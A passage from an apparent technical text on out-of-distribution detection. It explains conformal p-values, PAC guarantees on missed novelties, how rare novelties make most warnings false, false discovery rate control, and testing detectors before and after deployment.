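The 5% is also an average over possible held-out sets. With a single set of 999 inputs, the true rate typically differs from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points, and with 99 inputs by about 2 points. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) derives stricter p-values that are valid for the particular data an engineer has. It also provides a confidence limit on the false-warning rate that holds at every threshold at once, so the engineer can look at the results before choosing a threshold.

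### A guarantee against missed novelties

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) guarantees a detection rate by using unlabelled data from the place where the system will work. Its example is a classifier for freshwater insects. Biologists have a collection of only the known species and a new, unsorted sample that also contains other species, and they can estimate what share of the sample is from other species.

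At any threshold, the share of the mixed sample that the detector accepts is a weighted average of the shares for known and novel inputs:

A_mix = (1 − α) · A_known + α · A_novel

The first two shares can be counted, so the third follows:

A_novel = (A_mix − (1 − α) · A_known) / α

If 10% of the mixed sample is novel, and a threshold accepts 95% of the clean collection and 86.5% of the mixed sample, then the estimated share of novelties missed is (0.865 − 0.9 · 0.95)/0.1 = 0.10. The algorithm selects the lowest false-warning rate at which this estimate stays below a target.

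Dividing by α also magnifies sampling errors. If the detector had accepted 87.5% of the mixed sample instead of 86.5%, the estimate would have doubled to 0.20. The guarantee therefore needs a lot of data when novel inputs are rare. Suppose we want 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 10% of novel inputs, with 5% as the target and another 5% allowed for sampling error. The formula then requires about 315,000 inputs in each of the two collections if α is 10%, and about 35 million if α is 1%. In experiments on artificial data, Liu and colleagues often found detection rates below the target when the samples were small and novel inputs were rare.

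An upper limit on α is enough if the score doesn't rank novel inputs as more familiar than known ones, but using a limit above the true value causes more false warnings. With a limit of 20% in the example above, the estimated fraction of novelties missed would be (0.865 − 0.8 · 0.95)/0.2 = 0.53, and the algorithm would raise the threshold much further than necessary. A weak detector also causes more false warnings. With a random score, catching 90% of novel inputs means rejecting 90% of known ones.

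This guarantee doesn't contradict Fang and colleagues' impossibility theorems, because the algorithm has access to unlabeled novel inputs. The guarantee also assumes that future novel inputs come from the same distribution as the novel inputs in the mixed sample. That assumption may be reasonable for insects in one river, but it isn't for a disease that doesn't exist yet.

### How many warnings are correct?

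When novel inputs are rare, most warnings can be false even if the detector catches most novelties. With 1% novel inputs, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of known inputs gives 575 warnings per 10,000 inputs, of which only 80, or about 14%, are correct. The table shows how the share of correct warnings changes with the share of novel inputs.

| Share of novel inputs | Correct warnings per 10,000 inputs | False warnings per 10,000 inputs | Share of warnings that are correct |
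|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

When 1% of inputs are novel, a detector that catches 80% of them must reject no more than 0.8% of known inputs for half of its warnings to be correct. FPR95 doesn't measure performance at that threshold, because it describes the detector when it rejects 5% of known inputs.

The right threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose a lower threshold reduces false warnings from 5% to 1% of familiar inputs, but also reduces detection from 80% to 50% of novel inputs. Among 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are novel, this avoids 396 false warnings but misses 30 more novel inputs. The higher threshold is better if missing a novel input is more than about 13 times as harmful as a false warning. That may well be true for an allergen on a food-sorting line, where a false warning wastes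 one item, but it is less likely where every warning stops a vehicle.

Bates and colleagues show how conformal p-values can limit the expected share of warnings that are false, known as the false discovery rate, even when the share of novel inputs is unknown. The standard procedure, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, works on batches. For a batch of 1,000 inputs and a limit of 10%, it sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.1 · k/1,000, and gives warnings for the first k inputs. With 999 held-out inputs, no p-value can be lower than 0.001, so the procedure gives either no warnings or at least ten. With 9,999 held-out inputs, it can give a warning for a single input that is unusual enough. Because it needs a batch, the procedure is easier to use for a day's medical scans than for a moving car.

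### Testing before deployment

In their 2025 review of safety practice, Hodge and colleagues recommend writing measurable requirements for the detector before building it. A specification should set a maximum rate for one type of error at a stated rate of the other, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". Separate testers should then check the system on data that its developers didn't use, in a simulation or mock-up of the real conditions. The detection results can form part of the release criteria.

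The number of novel test inputs limits what such a test can establish. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of novel inputs, it has to catch all of about 300, since a detector that misses 1% would do this only about 5% of the time. Catching all 16 novel images in Anthony and colleagues' benchmark of metal nuts would show, with the same confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 17%. Even 300 images of one new class provide little evidence about how well the detector would catch another. The test images also need to be checked for known objects, which would otherwise count as missed novelties.

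Hodge and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on which novel samples the testers choose, and that fields other than image analysis lack standard datasets. They also object to treating detection rates as a measure of safety, because a component that works 99% of the time can still cause serious accidents in the remaining 1%, and some novel inputs do no harm. Testing therefore has to cover what the whole system does after a warning, such as calling an operator or switching to a slower, safer mode.

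For medical images, a test should separate new imaging conditions from new classes. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier should often cope with images from another hospital instead of rejecting them. Testers should therefore use images of known diseases from a new hospital to measure false warnings, and images of diseases missing from the training labels to measure missed novelties. In results published in 2026, Anthony and colleagues' detectors found red ink on skin photographs more easily than black ink. This suggests that a test with only one colour could be misleading, so testers should also vary the colour and appearance of objects such as ink marks.

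Testing also has to continue after deployment, because the inputs change. Hodge and colleagues distinguish sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, from slow ones, such as the growth of plants around a farm robot. A detector that checks one input at a time may miss a slow change, so they recommend monitoring the distribution of inputs over longer periods as well. One method, taken from factory quality control, plots a measure such as the average Mahalanobis distance over time and gives a warning when it leaves its normal range.

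Retraining the classifier changes its features and scores, so any guarantee for the old threshold no longer holds. The engineer has to refit the detector, set a new threshold on held-out inputs and repeat the tests.
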